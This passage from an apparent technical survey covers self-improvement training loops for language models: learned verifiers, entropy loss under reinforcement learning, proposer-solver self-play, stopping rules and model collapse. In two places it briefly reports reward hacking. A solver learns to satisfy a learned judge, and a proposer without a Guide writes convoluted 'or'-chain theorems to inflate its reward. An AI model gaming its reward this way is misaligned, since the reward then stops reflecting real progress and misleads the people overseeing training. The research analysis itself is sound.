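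The first use of this verifier does not change the solver's weights. The solver writes a solution, and the verifier either accepts it or explains what is wrong so that the solver can try again, for up to 20 rounds. On contest problems that Qwen3-8B had solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, accuracy reached 27.4%, compared with 20.6% when the untrained model was the verifier. On the hardest science questions it reached 21.0%, compared with 2.1%. The untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy did not change, much as in Zhou's experiment. The trained verifier's scores followed accuracy more closely.

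The second use is a training loop. Wu and Raghunathan took a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it further on these multi-round attempts, with the verifier frozen. The table gives the solver's pass@1 on hard contest problems on its first attempt, without verifier feedback, and after 20 rounds of feedback.

| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
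|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Further training with the solver's own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Further training with the STV verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Running ordinary reinforcement learning for longer gave no gain, so the new loop did get past a plateau. But the solver achieved about four fifths of the improvement in the first attempt by writing its own feedback, without the trained verifier. Wu and Raghunathan say on their project page that the structure of the loop accounts for most of the training gain. The trained verifier helped more when it was also used at test time.

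The reward in all three rows was also grounded, since it compared the final answer with a known one. The learned verifier only gave advice, so bad advice could waste an attempt but couldn't earn a reward for a wrong answer. Zhou's judge did control the reward, and the solver learned to satisfy the judge. STV is therefore good evidence that a learned verifier can help a solver reach answers that an exact check then confirms. It provides no evidence that such a verifier can replace the check, and training the verifier requires reference solutions.

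Wu and Raghunathan ran only one iteration, and left open whether the method works on larger models or outside maths and science. A longer loop would also have to retrain its verifier as the solver improved, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did. Wu and Raghunathan's results suggest that this verifier could be smaller than the solver. After STV training, a 4-billion-weight verifier guided the 8-billion-weight solver to 26.4%, one percentage point below the result with a verifier as large as the solver.

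## Loss of variety in the model's answers

Training on rewarded answers makes a model's answers less varied, because it makes those answers more likely and the alternatives rarer. After enough rounds, the model attempts a problem in nearly the same way every time. Its attempts then differ too little for selecting among them to help much, so the loop eventually stops improving even with a perfect verifier.

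### How rewards narrow a model

Suppose a model solves a problem by method X on 50% of its attempts and by method Y on 10%, and fails on the other 40%. Both methods earn the full reward, so one might expect both to become more common at the same rate. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show why they don't. If each option $a$ has its own logit $z_a$, one step of policy-gradient training changes it by

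$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the option's probability, $A(a)$ is its advantage (here, its reward minus the average reward) and $\eta$ is the step size. X and Y have the same advantage, but X comes up five times as often, so its logit rises five times as fast. The table follows this formula through many small steps.

| | Method X | Method Y | Failed attempts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
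| Start | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.94 |
| When 90% of attempts succeed | 82% | 8% | 10% | 0.59 |
| When 99% of attempts succeed | 96% | 3% | 1% | 0.19 |

Y always earned as much reward as X, yet the model now uses Y less than a third as often as it did at the start. Fine-tuning the model until it exactly matched its successful attempts would instead have kept X five times as common as Y. By the last row, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain only successes, so GRPO makes no update from them and Y has little chance to recover.

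The last column is the entropy of the model's choice,

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a),$$

which is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 0.69 for an even split between two. For a language model, Cui and colleagues compute this at every token and average it over the model's answers to training problems. They also derive an approximate formula for how one step changes it:

$$H_{k+1} - H_k \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\; \pi(a)A(a)\big).$$

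Entropy falls when the most likely options also get the highest rewards, and can rise when rare options do. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance between an option's likelihood and its reward stayed positive throughout and closely tracked the fall in entropy. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's most likely answer is usually right.

*ENVS* (2026), a paper on software agents, adds that these losses compound because each update uses attempts from a model that the previous update has already narrowed. Its claim that this kind of training can't increase entropy without an explicit bonus is too strong, since the formula allows entropy to rise when rare attempts win. In practice, they seldom win often enough to do this.

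### Entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using maths and programming problems. Entropy and accuracy both changed mostly at the start. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the lost entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. For each model, the researchers could fit the relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ with

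$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. With made-up values of $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.9$, a fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0.25 raises accuracy from 24% to 39%, and a further fall to 0 raises it to 50%. That last figure, $b - a$, is the ceiling, because there is no more entropy to lose.

When fitted to the first 36 steps of training Qwen2.5 models, the formula predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Switching from GRPO to either of two other algorithms did not change the curve.

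Cui and colleagues conclude that the model gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when the entropy runs out. But a smooth curve with two adjustable constants will usually fit two quantities that change quickly and then level off together, so the formula doesn't establish that one causes the other. Cui and colleagues also say the relation may not be universal, because studies with other starting models, or with attempts from other models, found different patterns. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that accuracy can rise without entropy falling, and that entropy is a poor guide to accuracy on most benchmarks. It also links severe entropy loss to poor calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well.

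Narrowing isn't always harmful, either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that some researchers deliberately trained models to minimise entropy and saw them improve.

### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how narrowing a model's answers can help. A model that trains on its own judgments can't gain new information, but it may recognise a good answer more easily than it can produce one. Training can then move probability towards the answers it rates highest, which the researchers call sharpening. The model learns to give in one attempt an answer that it would otherwise have found only by writing and comparing many.

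Their main example of such a rating is the probability that the model assigns to a complete answer. Suppose a model begins an answer with step A 60% of the time and step B 40% of the time. After A, it splits evenly between ten endings, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, it chooses one particular ending 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Taking the most likely option at each step leads to A and then to a 6% answer. Sampling five answers and keeping the most probable one gives the 36% answer about 89% of the time. If the model then trains on these selected answers, it can learn to give that answer about 89% of the time.

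In practice, a model has far too many possible answers to compare them all. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known. Huang and colleagues tried choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers with seven models on six tasks. This often beat taking the most likely token at each step, and fine-tuning on the chosen answers also improved the models they tested it on.

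The account depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the answers a model rates highest tend to be better. This held for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, where correct answers were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones. Where it fails, sharpening reinforces errors, as training on majority votes can. The second is coverage, meaning that the starting model gives good answers a reasonable probability. If the best answer turns up once in a million attempts, a loop that samples 50 will almost never see it. Huang and colleagues prove that their filtering method is close to the best possible in the worst case when coverage is good, and that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes work without good coverage. The proofs use the model's own log-probabilities as the reward and assume that training finds the best available model.

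An exact verifier removes the need for the first assumption, but not for coverage.

### The same pass@1 with a lower pass@8

Ordinary accuracy can hide a loss of variety. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has the same average accuracy as one that always solves the first and never solves the second.

| | First problem | Second problem | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 99.6% |
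| Narrow model | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The two models are equally useful to someone who takes the first answer. Someone who can check answers, for example by running tests on a program, would do almost twice as well with the varied model. The varied model is also the better starting point for more training, because GRPO could learn from nearly all of its groups of eight attempts and from none of the narrow model's. In a loop that writes its own problems, the proposer would also find few problems of middling difficulty for the narrow model.

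### Accuracy up, variety down

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked for this hidden loss in the loops common at the time. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights and four sets of problems (CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and MBPP). Each model first trained on the solutions supplied with a dataset. In each later round, the model wrote 50 answers per problem, and the researchers sorted these into right and wrong by comparing them with the stored answers. They then either fine-tuned the model on the right answers, ran DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, or alternated between the two. The table shows each method's best accuracy on GSM8K.

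| | After the first fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on right answers | DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.6% | 53.9% | 48.5% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.4% | 69.1% | 71.0% | 73.3% |

Accuracy levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. Gains on MATH and MBPP were smaller, some under one point. The figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever round scored best on the test. DPO tended to help models that already solved many of the problems, while weaker starting models did better with fine-tuning on correct answers.

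While accuracy rose, the models' solutions became less varied, and the models did worse on problems unlike those they had trained on. Wu and colleagues call this "self-improvement reversal". The loops checked final answers against stored ones, so the decline can't have come from a model misjudging its own work.

### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can reach?

Wu and colleagues studied loops with a few large rounds. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the same problem. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from models before and after training, and compared pass@k in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher when $k$ was small, but the starting models overtook them when $k$ reached the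 tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a starting model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

One experiment followed Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training on 2,000 contest problems. The table gives results on 821 similar problems that it hadn't trained on.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
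| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 43. Similarly, on the 2024 AIME, a Qwen2.5-7B base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems, while its trained version could solve 19, all of which the base model could also solve.

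Lucky guesses could account for some of the correct answers on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, and a model with more varied wrong answers would get more lucky hits. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that were easy to guess, which left 18, and read the solutions to the hardest ones. They could judge the starting model's work on six of these, and it had found at least one sound solution to five. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Guessing probably inflates the pass@k figures on AIME, but it doesn't explain the overall result.

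Lower entropy only partly explains the loss of variety. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed lower. More randomness in choosing each token doesn't bring back an approach that training has made very unlikely.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model sets the limit on what current reinforcement learning can achieve, though this limit looks a little less absolute in their own data. When they compared six algorithms after short training, pass@256 on the contest problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six finished slightly above the starting model's 69.1%. In one set of programming problems, the trained model solved a problem that the starting model hadn't. But a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every $k$, so the limit isn't just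 a result of how pass@k works.

ProRL, a 2025 paper, argues instead that longer reinforcement learning can extend what the starting model could reach. Longer training alone seems unlikely to do this, because pass@256 fell at every stage of the GRPO run. But that run lasted only 450 steps, compared with the 10,400 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger runs could eventually overtake the starting model.

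The disagreement depends partly on what "reach" means. Even random text would contain a correct solution after enough attempts, so a model's reach always depends on the number of attempts allowed. If training raised the chance of solving a problem from one in 10,000 to one in two, most people would call that a new ability. The test that Yue and colleagues used would detect it, since pass@256 on that problem would go from 2.5% to nearly 100%. But a loop that makes eight attempts per visit to the problem would need about 1,250 visits on average to solve it once. Such a gain would almost certainly have to come from skills learned on other problems, so the variety of the training problems matters at least as much as the number of steps.

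Evidence from 2026 mostly supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion for short runs. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues described earlier, self-training helped with far fewer of the hardest problems than distillation did. SPELL's gain in pass@8 is evidence against the conclusion, but Yue and colleagues also found trained models ahead at small $k$, so this gain is inconclusive. It is still unclear whether long runs that preserve variety can go further.

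### Ways to preserve variety

The traditional remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the reward. Cui and colleagues found that small bonuses had little effect and a large one made entropy grow out of control. A medium-sized one kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy. Penalising distance from the starting model also kept entropy stable, but lowered accuracy.

They then looked for the tokens responsible. In the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the average token had a covariance of 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.7. Their two remedies act only on these high-covariance tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of them out of each update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the model's probabilities at those tokens. The table compares average accuracy on seven maths tests. "Clip-higher", a simpler remedy, lets each update raise a token's probability further than usual.

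| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO did, and accuracy was also higher. The curve linking lower entropy to higher accuracy therefore describes training without such controls, not a fixed limit. The bigger model's largest gains were on the two AIME tests, which have only 30 problems each, and on one of them clip-higher did almost as well as KL-Cov (35.6% against 36.8%). These tests measure average accuracy, so they don't show whether the trained models can solve problems that the starting models couldn't.

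*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) criticises how Clip-Cov and KL-Cov choose their tokens. The formula for the change in entropy compares the options at one point in an answer, but these methods compare tokens from across a batch as if they all came from the same point. According to the paper, this distorts the estimate and can hold back tokens that are useful for exploration.

Other methods also raise entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a limited entropy term to each token's advantage, partly because words that direct the reasoning, such as "however", tend to appear where entropy is high. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) rewards correct answers sampled at a high temperature, which can slow or reverse the loss of entropy. It reports higher pass@1 and pass@k than other reinforcement-learning methods. This is encouraging, but beating the starting model at large $k$ would be a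 harder test.

High entropy alone doesn't keep accuracy improving. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with clip-higher, which prevented entropy from collapsing, but accuracy still stalled later. Early in training, the high-entropy tokens included words such as "wait" and "perhaps". By step 80, more routine words such as "so" and "let" had largely replaced them, so the model was more uncertain about its phrasing than about its approach. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up while accuracy zigzagged. A run with Clip-Cov did well at first, but its answers later became very short. The collection recommends Clip-Cov to slow the loss of variety, but warns that it doesn't prevent every collapse.

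## Why problem-writing loops rise, level off and decline

When a model writes its own training problems, both the problems and the answers can lose variety. Most of these loops improve for a few rounds, level off, and get worse if training continues. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average on seven maths tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base reached 54.7 and fell only to 53.1, about four points above its starting score. Each round had only 15 solver steps, so the smaller model lost nearly all of its gain within 75 steps.

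In the 2026 study that compared STaR, SPIN and R-Zero, Wang and colleagues also tracked accuracy on MATH problems over 15 rounds, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Loop | Best accuracy | Round of best accuracy | Accuracy after round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, checked against true answers | 43.0% | 4 | 28.9% |
| STaR | 45.4% | 9 | 36.4% |
| SPIN | 47.6% | 7 | 37.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% | 9 | 41.6% |
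| R-Zero | 48.7% | 9 | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 49.9% | 8 | 45.5% |

One passage of the paper calls the plain loop R-Zero, but the tables list the two separately, and R-Zero peaked in round 9. Li and colleagues saw R-Zero peak in round 3, so the timing seems to depend heavily on the details of training and testing. The accuracies are also low for MATH, since the same paper gives the untrained model 68% in its main comparison. The two sets of figures were probably scored differently, so the changes between rounds are more informative than the levels.

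The plain loop lost variety as well as accuracy. Between rounds 4 and 15, pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the number of distinct correct solutions among eight attempts fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per problem. Part of the second drop comes from having fewer correct answers, but the correct solutions also became more alike. About 77% of them were distinct at the peak and 61% at the end.

R-Zero's labels became less accurate each round, an obvious source of trouble. But bad labels can't be the whole explanation, because the plain loop used true answers and fell furthest. Loops can also decline without a proposer. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on a fixed set of competitive-programming tasks, with a program grading the answers. Pass@1 peaked within tens of training steps and then fell, sometimes almost to zero, and penalizing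 changes to the model did not prevent the drop.

Chen and colleagues say training collapses by default if either the data gate or the reward's link to reality fails, but Lin's models collapsed even with fixed tasks and automatic grading. So training can collapse without a proposer, and adding one creates more ways for it to fail.

### Questions that only look new

R-Zero's repetition penalty is based only on wording within one batch. Li and colleagues found that this penalty shrank over five rounds, as though the questions were becoming more varied. But when they used GPT-4o to compare each new question with the three most similar questions from earlier rounds, the share classified as repeats rose from 71% to 84%. The prompt told GPT-4o to lean towards calling a question a repeat, so both percentages are probably too high, but this doesn't explain the rise.

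A question about chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs shares few words with one about motorcycles and cars with 35 vehicles and 94 wheels. Both lead to the same two equations, so a solver that has mastered one learns almost nothing from the other.

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Diverse, compares questions by the methods needed to solve them. A coding model turns each question into a short Python program with generic variable names, and a second model turns the program into a list of numbers, with similar programs getting similar lists. The proposer loses reward when its question is close to others in the batch, to any single earlier question, or to the earlier questions on average. Old questions make up 30% of the solver's training mixture.

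With these changes, the smaller model kept improving for all five rounds and reached 52.6. Removing the memory of earlier questions lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of methods lowered it by 2.1. Dropping only the old questions from the solver's training lowered it by 1.4, which suggests that some of the decline in such loops is forgetting. The share of new questions that counted as repeats fell from 59% to 53%. In the 15-round runs, R-Diverse had the highest peak but still lost more than four points afterwards, so it appears to delay the decline rather than prevent it.

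### Self-Guided Self-Play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked how many problems from a fixed list a loop can solve over a long run. Their list had 3,323 theorems in Lean, mostly translated from school and university maths problems. They had removed theorems that existing provers solved easily and those that another model judged impossible to prove.

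Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts with three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a Lean prover with 7 billion weights. One copy is the solver and another is the proposer, which the paper calls the Conjecturer. The third, the Guide, scores the proposer's theorems. Each round has four steps.

1. For every target theorem that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
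2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on the accepted proofs, leaving out theorems that it proved in more than half of its attempts.
4. The proposer trains on a reward that combines the solver's success rate with the Guide's score. The Guide doesn't change.

If the solver proves a new theorem in a share $s$ of its attempts, the difficulty part of the reward is

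$$R_{\text{solve}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s \text{ is in the top 30\% of the batch},\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The Guide rates the theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also records whether any assumptions are redundant (1) or not (0). A complexity of 3 or 4 gives a score of zero. Otherwise,

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big).$$

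The proposer's reward is the product of the two parts, rescaled within each batch. Suppose the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it a relevance score of 4 and a complexity score of 1 and finds no redundant assumptions. The reward before rescaling is $0.75 \times 6 = 4.5$. A harder theorem that the solver proves only once would earn nothing if its conclusion were a messy combination of unrelated clauses.

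The Guide's judgment is less independent than the method's name suggests. Bailey and colleagues wrote its rubric to penalize flaws they had found in theorems from a long trial run. They also fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model gave a readable score only about half the time.

### What the loop achieved

Reinforcement learning on the targets alone proved 1,977 of them, or 59%, in 4 million model outputs. Self-Guided Self-Play proved nearly 10% of the remaining 1,346 in 8 million outputs. That is encouraging, but the comparison favors Self-Guided Self-Play because it had twice as many outputs, and a second run of plain reinforcement learning would probably also have proved some theorems that the first run missed.

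To compare the methods' long-run limits, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved after $C$ outputs:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting share, $A$ is the ceiling, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ set the curve's midpoint and steepness. The fitted ceiling was 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning alone. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data moved the ceiling by about 1.1%, so the researchers treat smaller differences with caution.

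After 6.3 million outputs, the 7-billion-weight model had proved more targets than the 671-billion-weight version of the same prover did with four attempts at each. The researchers use this comparison only as a yardstick. The small model had trained on the targets and produced about 1,900 outputs for each, and a target counted as proved if any attempt succeeded. The result shows how far a small model can get with a lot of practice on a fixed list, but not that it is the better prover.

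The count of proved targets can never fall, so it can't show whether the solver got worse. But pass@8 on the targets also rose steadily, which is better evidence that the solver was not forgetting. The experiment didn't measure whether the model improved on new theorems, and the other loops declined on that kind of test.

### What proposer collapse looks like

Bailey and colleagues also ran versions of the loop with one or more parts removed or changed.

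| Version | Targets proved | Proposed theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% | Stayed close to the targets in length and form |
| No Guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% | Many more were provable, but they became long and convoluted |
| Frozen proposer | Fewer than without the Guide, more than reinforcement learning alone | The solver gradually mastered them and ran short of useful ones |
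| No target in the prompt and no Guide | No better than reinforcement learning alone | Many were hard and provable, but they didn't help with the targets |
| Solver objective that loses entropy | No better than that objective alone | The proposer earned too little reward to learn |

Proposer collapse is clearest in the version without the Guide. After about 4 million outputs, its proposer started to write theorems whose conclusions were long chains of alternatives joined by "or". Such conclusions grew to over 80% of the total, compared with under 10% among the targets, and the average conclusion became almost ten times as long. For one target, the full method proposed a related theorem that assumed an order for some side lengths, a case that a proof of the target has to handle, while the version without the Guide produced a convoluted list of alternatives.

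These theorems probably earned reward because "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true. Adding false alternatives gives the solver more wrong paths to try without making the theorem impossible to prove. The solver's success rate falls, so the reward rises, but the solver practises little except picking the provable part.

The collapse was severe, but it lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6 points, not much more than the uncertainty of the fit. The full method did stay ahead throughout training, so the Guide probably helps. Showing the proposer an unsolved target mattered more. Two versions without the Guide differ mainly in whether the proposer sees a target, and only the version with a target beat reinforcement learning alone. This weakens the paper's argument that proposer collapse is the main reason such loops level off, since a proposer can write tidy theorems that are irrelevant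 to what the solver needs.

AlphaProof also keeps the model that writes its problem variants fixed. This prevents the model from learning to exploit its reward, but also from adapting as the solver improves.

### When the solver stops the proposer from learning

The last version in the table replaced the solver's training objective with CISPO, a relative of GRPO. The solver's entropy fell quickly, and the solver ended up proving each theorem in either all eight attempts or none. The proposer's reward is zero in both cases, so the proposer had nothing to learn from. With a fixed set of problems, the solver's loss of variety would affect only the solver's own training.

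Bailey and colleagues' usual objective trains only on successful proofs of theorems that the solver finds difficult. Under this objective, the solver's entropy fell without a proposer, though more slowly than under CISPO. It stayed stable with a proposer, perhaps because the solver kept getting unfamiliar theorems. The researchers suggest that CISPO could also work with an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but they didn't test this.

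### Can a loop run out of information?

Liu and colleagues, who named the roles of proposer, solver and verifier, offer a more general explanation. If one model plays all three roles, every question, answer and score comes from its own weights, so training on them can't add information to the weights. But it can make the information already there usable. A model that can multiply can compute 61 × 53 = 3,233 and then ask for the factors of 3,233. The weights already determined everything in that question, but practice on many like it might teach the model to factorise, which it couldn't do before.

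To make this precise, they define learnable information relative to a learner with limited size and computing power. Among the models $P$ that fit those limits, take the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the model's description and the other term is how badly it predicts the data $X$. The length of the best model measures the structure that the learner can extract, and its remaining prediction error measures what still looks random to it. Very easy data scores low on both. Data that is far too hard has little extractable structure and a large error. Useful training data lies between these extremes, and what counts as useful changes as the learner improves.

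Liu and colleagues estimated learnable information by training a model on a set of problems and adding up how much better the finished model predicted each token than it had when it first saw that token. Among the three puzzle types from Absolute Zero, induction puzzles had the most learnable information. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the estimate swung up and down instead of rising, while the solver got worse. This is consistent with their claim that lasting improvement needs learnable information to keep increasing, but they don't show a loop in which it did increase and the gains continued. They also note that the measure is recent and not yet widely validated.

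Wang and colleagues prove a formal version of the claim that a loop adds nothing. Let $P_t$ be the model's weights in round $t$ and $X$ the ability it is trying to acquire. If nothing in the loop carries any signal about $X$ except the weights, then

$$I(P_{t+1}; X) \le I(P_t; X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The proof is short because the new weights depend only on the old weights and random noise. But the assumption excludes most successful loops. A Python interpreter, the Lean checker and a list of true answers all supply a signal from outside, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge for true answers. The plain loop had true answers and fell furthest, so this theorem can't explain its decline. The inequality also limits only information, and a model with no new information could still go on getting better at using what it has.

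### A signal for when to stop

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that newly written problems become less valuable as a loop runs, and that standard evaluation doesn't clearly show this. Wang and colleagues looked for a warning sign in their plain loop, but reward variance, the model's entropy and two measures of variety in wording all fluctuated without predicting the decline.

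Their own measure compares each round's data with the previous round's. They fine-tune a small language model, Pythia-160M, on the questions and answers of round $t-1$, and use it to compute the average negative log-probability per token, $\bar\ell$, of both rounds:

$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1}).$$

If the new data is harder to predict than the old, $C_t$ is positive. If the small model fitted the old data exactly, $C_t$ would equal the KL divergence between the two rounds' distributions plus the change in entropy. The table applies this case to made-up data in which each item is either algebra or geometry.

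| Previous round | New round | $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% algebra, 50% geometry | The same | 0 |
| 50% algebra, 50% geometry | 90% algebra, 10% geometry | 0 |
| 80% algebra, 20% geometry | 95% algebra, 5% geometry | −0.21 |
| 90% algebra, 10% geometry | 50% algebra, 50% geometry | 0.88 |

A value near zero can therefore mean that nothing has changed or that the data has narrowed, and either is a reason to stop. A positive value is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues call $C_t$ "learnable information gain", but it measures novelty, and new kinds of nonsense also count as novel. A proposer that switched to long chains of alternatives would probably raise $C_t$ for a round or two. Liu and colleagues use nearly the same name for a different measure, which is meant to separate structure from noise.

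The method built on this measure, ATRI, gives more weight to novel questions and answers, and stops training once $C_t$ has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. On Qwen3-4B-Base it averaged 53.6 on the seven maths tests, compared with 52.6 for R-Diverse in the same study. Without stopping or reweighting, the average was 50.2. Stopping alone raised it to 52.5, and reweighting alone raised it to 51.3.

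In all six 15-round runs, $C_t$ fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. It also did so one round before the peak with Llama-3.1-8B and with programming problems. Across the six runs, the models returned by the stopping rule averaged 46.3% accuracy, compared with 39.0% after the final round. But the ordinary method, which stops when accuracy on held-out questions no longer improves, averaged 47.0% and did at least as well on every loop. The new rule is therefore useful mainly where no questions with known answers are available.

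The warning rule's reliability is still uncertain. When the researchers switched a loop from maths to programming without refitting the small model, the warning came two rounds after the peak. They tested the rule with majority votes or true answers, but not with a learned judge. The exact threshold seems to matter little, since three other values from half to three times the default lowered ATRI's average by 0.3 to 1.1 points.

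### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Measured benefit | What it needs from outside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising repeated methods | 52.6 after five rounds, against R-Zero's best of 49.1 | A coding model and a model that compares programs |
| A quality judge for problems | Fitted ceiling of 67.1%, against 65.5% | A rubric based on flaws that people had noticed |
| Adding outside questions after the loop stalls | 55.7, against 53.6 | A large collection of questions |
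| Stopping when held-out accuracy stalls | 47.0%, against 39.0% after 15 rounds | Questions with known answers |
| Stopping when $C_t$ stays low | 46.3%, against 39.0% after 15 rounds | A small language model |

The rows use different tests, so the sizes of their effects aren't comparable. Early stopping can at best return the model from the peak, and it may fail to do that. When Lin tried it with GRPO, two of three runs improved, but the third collapsed in its final stage, leaving an average accuracy of 17%. The other three remedies are meant to raise the peak by adding something the loop couldn't supply.

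Outside questions are the most direct way to do this. Wang and colleagues split the last round's data into right and wrong answers and fitted a small model to each group. They then picked outside questions that resembled the wrong group more than the right one and also differed from the previous round. With the same number of questions, this method beat both random selection and selection by difficulty. Only the questions came from outside, and the model still produced and checked its own answers, so wrong labels remain a risk.

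Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer. R-Zero fell 6.2 points from its peak on the 4-billion-weight model and 1.6 points on the 8-billion-weight one. Larger models may decline less, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Bailey and colleagues expect larger proposers to write better problems but leave the question open.

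## Training successive models on generated text

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety when successive models train on text that earlier ones generated. The loops that decline after a few rounds have at least a poor verifier, but model collapse can occur without a verifier or a designed loop. Developers train new models on web pages, and a growing share of those pages contains text from older models, so it could happen unintentionally.

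By the zero-gradient argument, training a model on its own samples does not change it on average. But every sample is finite, so each new model also learns the random deviations in its training sample. Nothing in the generated text distinguishes these deviations from patterns in the original data, so the next model learns them too, and the errors accumulate from one generation of models to the next.

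### Refitting a normal distribution to its own samples

The effect already appears in a normal distribution, which has only a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. In each generation, draw $n$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the current distribution and fit a new one. The new mean is the sample average $\bar x$, and the new variance is

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 = \frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2 = \frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 - (\bar x-\mu)^2.$$

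The first term on the right averages $\sigma^2$. The second averages $\sigma^2/n$, which is the variance of an average of $n$ numbers. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_{\text{new}}^2\right] = \left(1-\frac1n\right)\sigma^2.$$

A sample's average is calculated from the sample itself, so the numbers are slightly closer to it than to the true mean. After $t$ generations, the expected variance is $(1-1/n)^t$ times the original. With samples of $n = 100$, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations, and with $n = 10{,}000$, about 99%.

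Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, but the correction doesn't prevent collapse. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove that the expected standard deviation still shrinks towards zero. The expected variance stays constant only because the variance grows a lot in a few runs. With $n = 100$, the median run keeps a bit over a third of its variance after 100 generations. The mean also drifts, and by then its average squared distance from the true mean equals the original variance.

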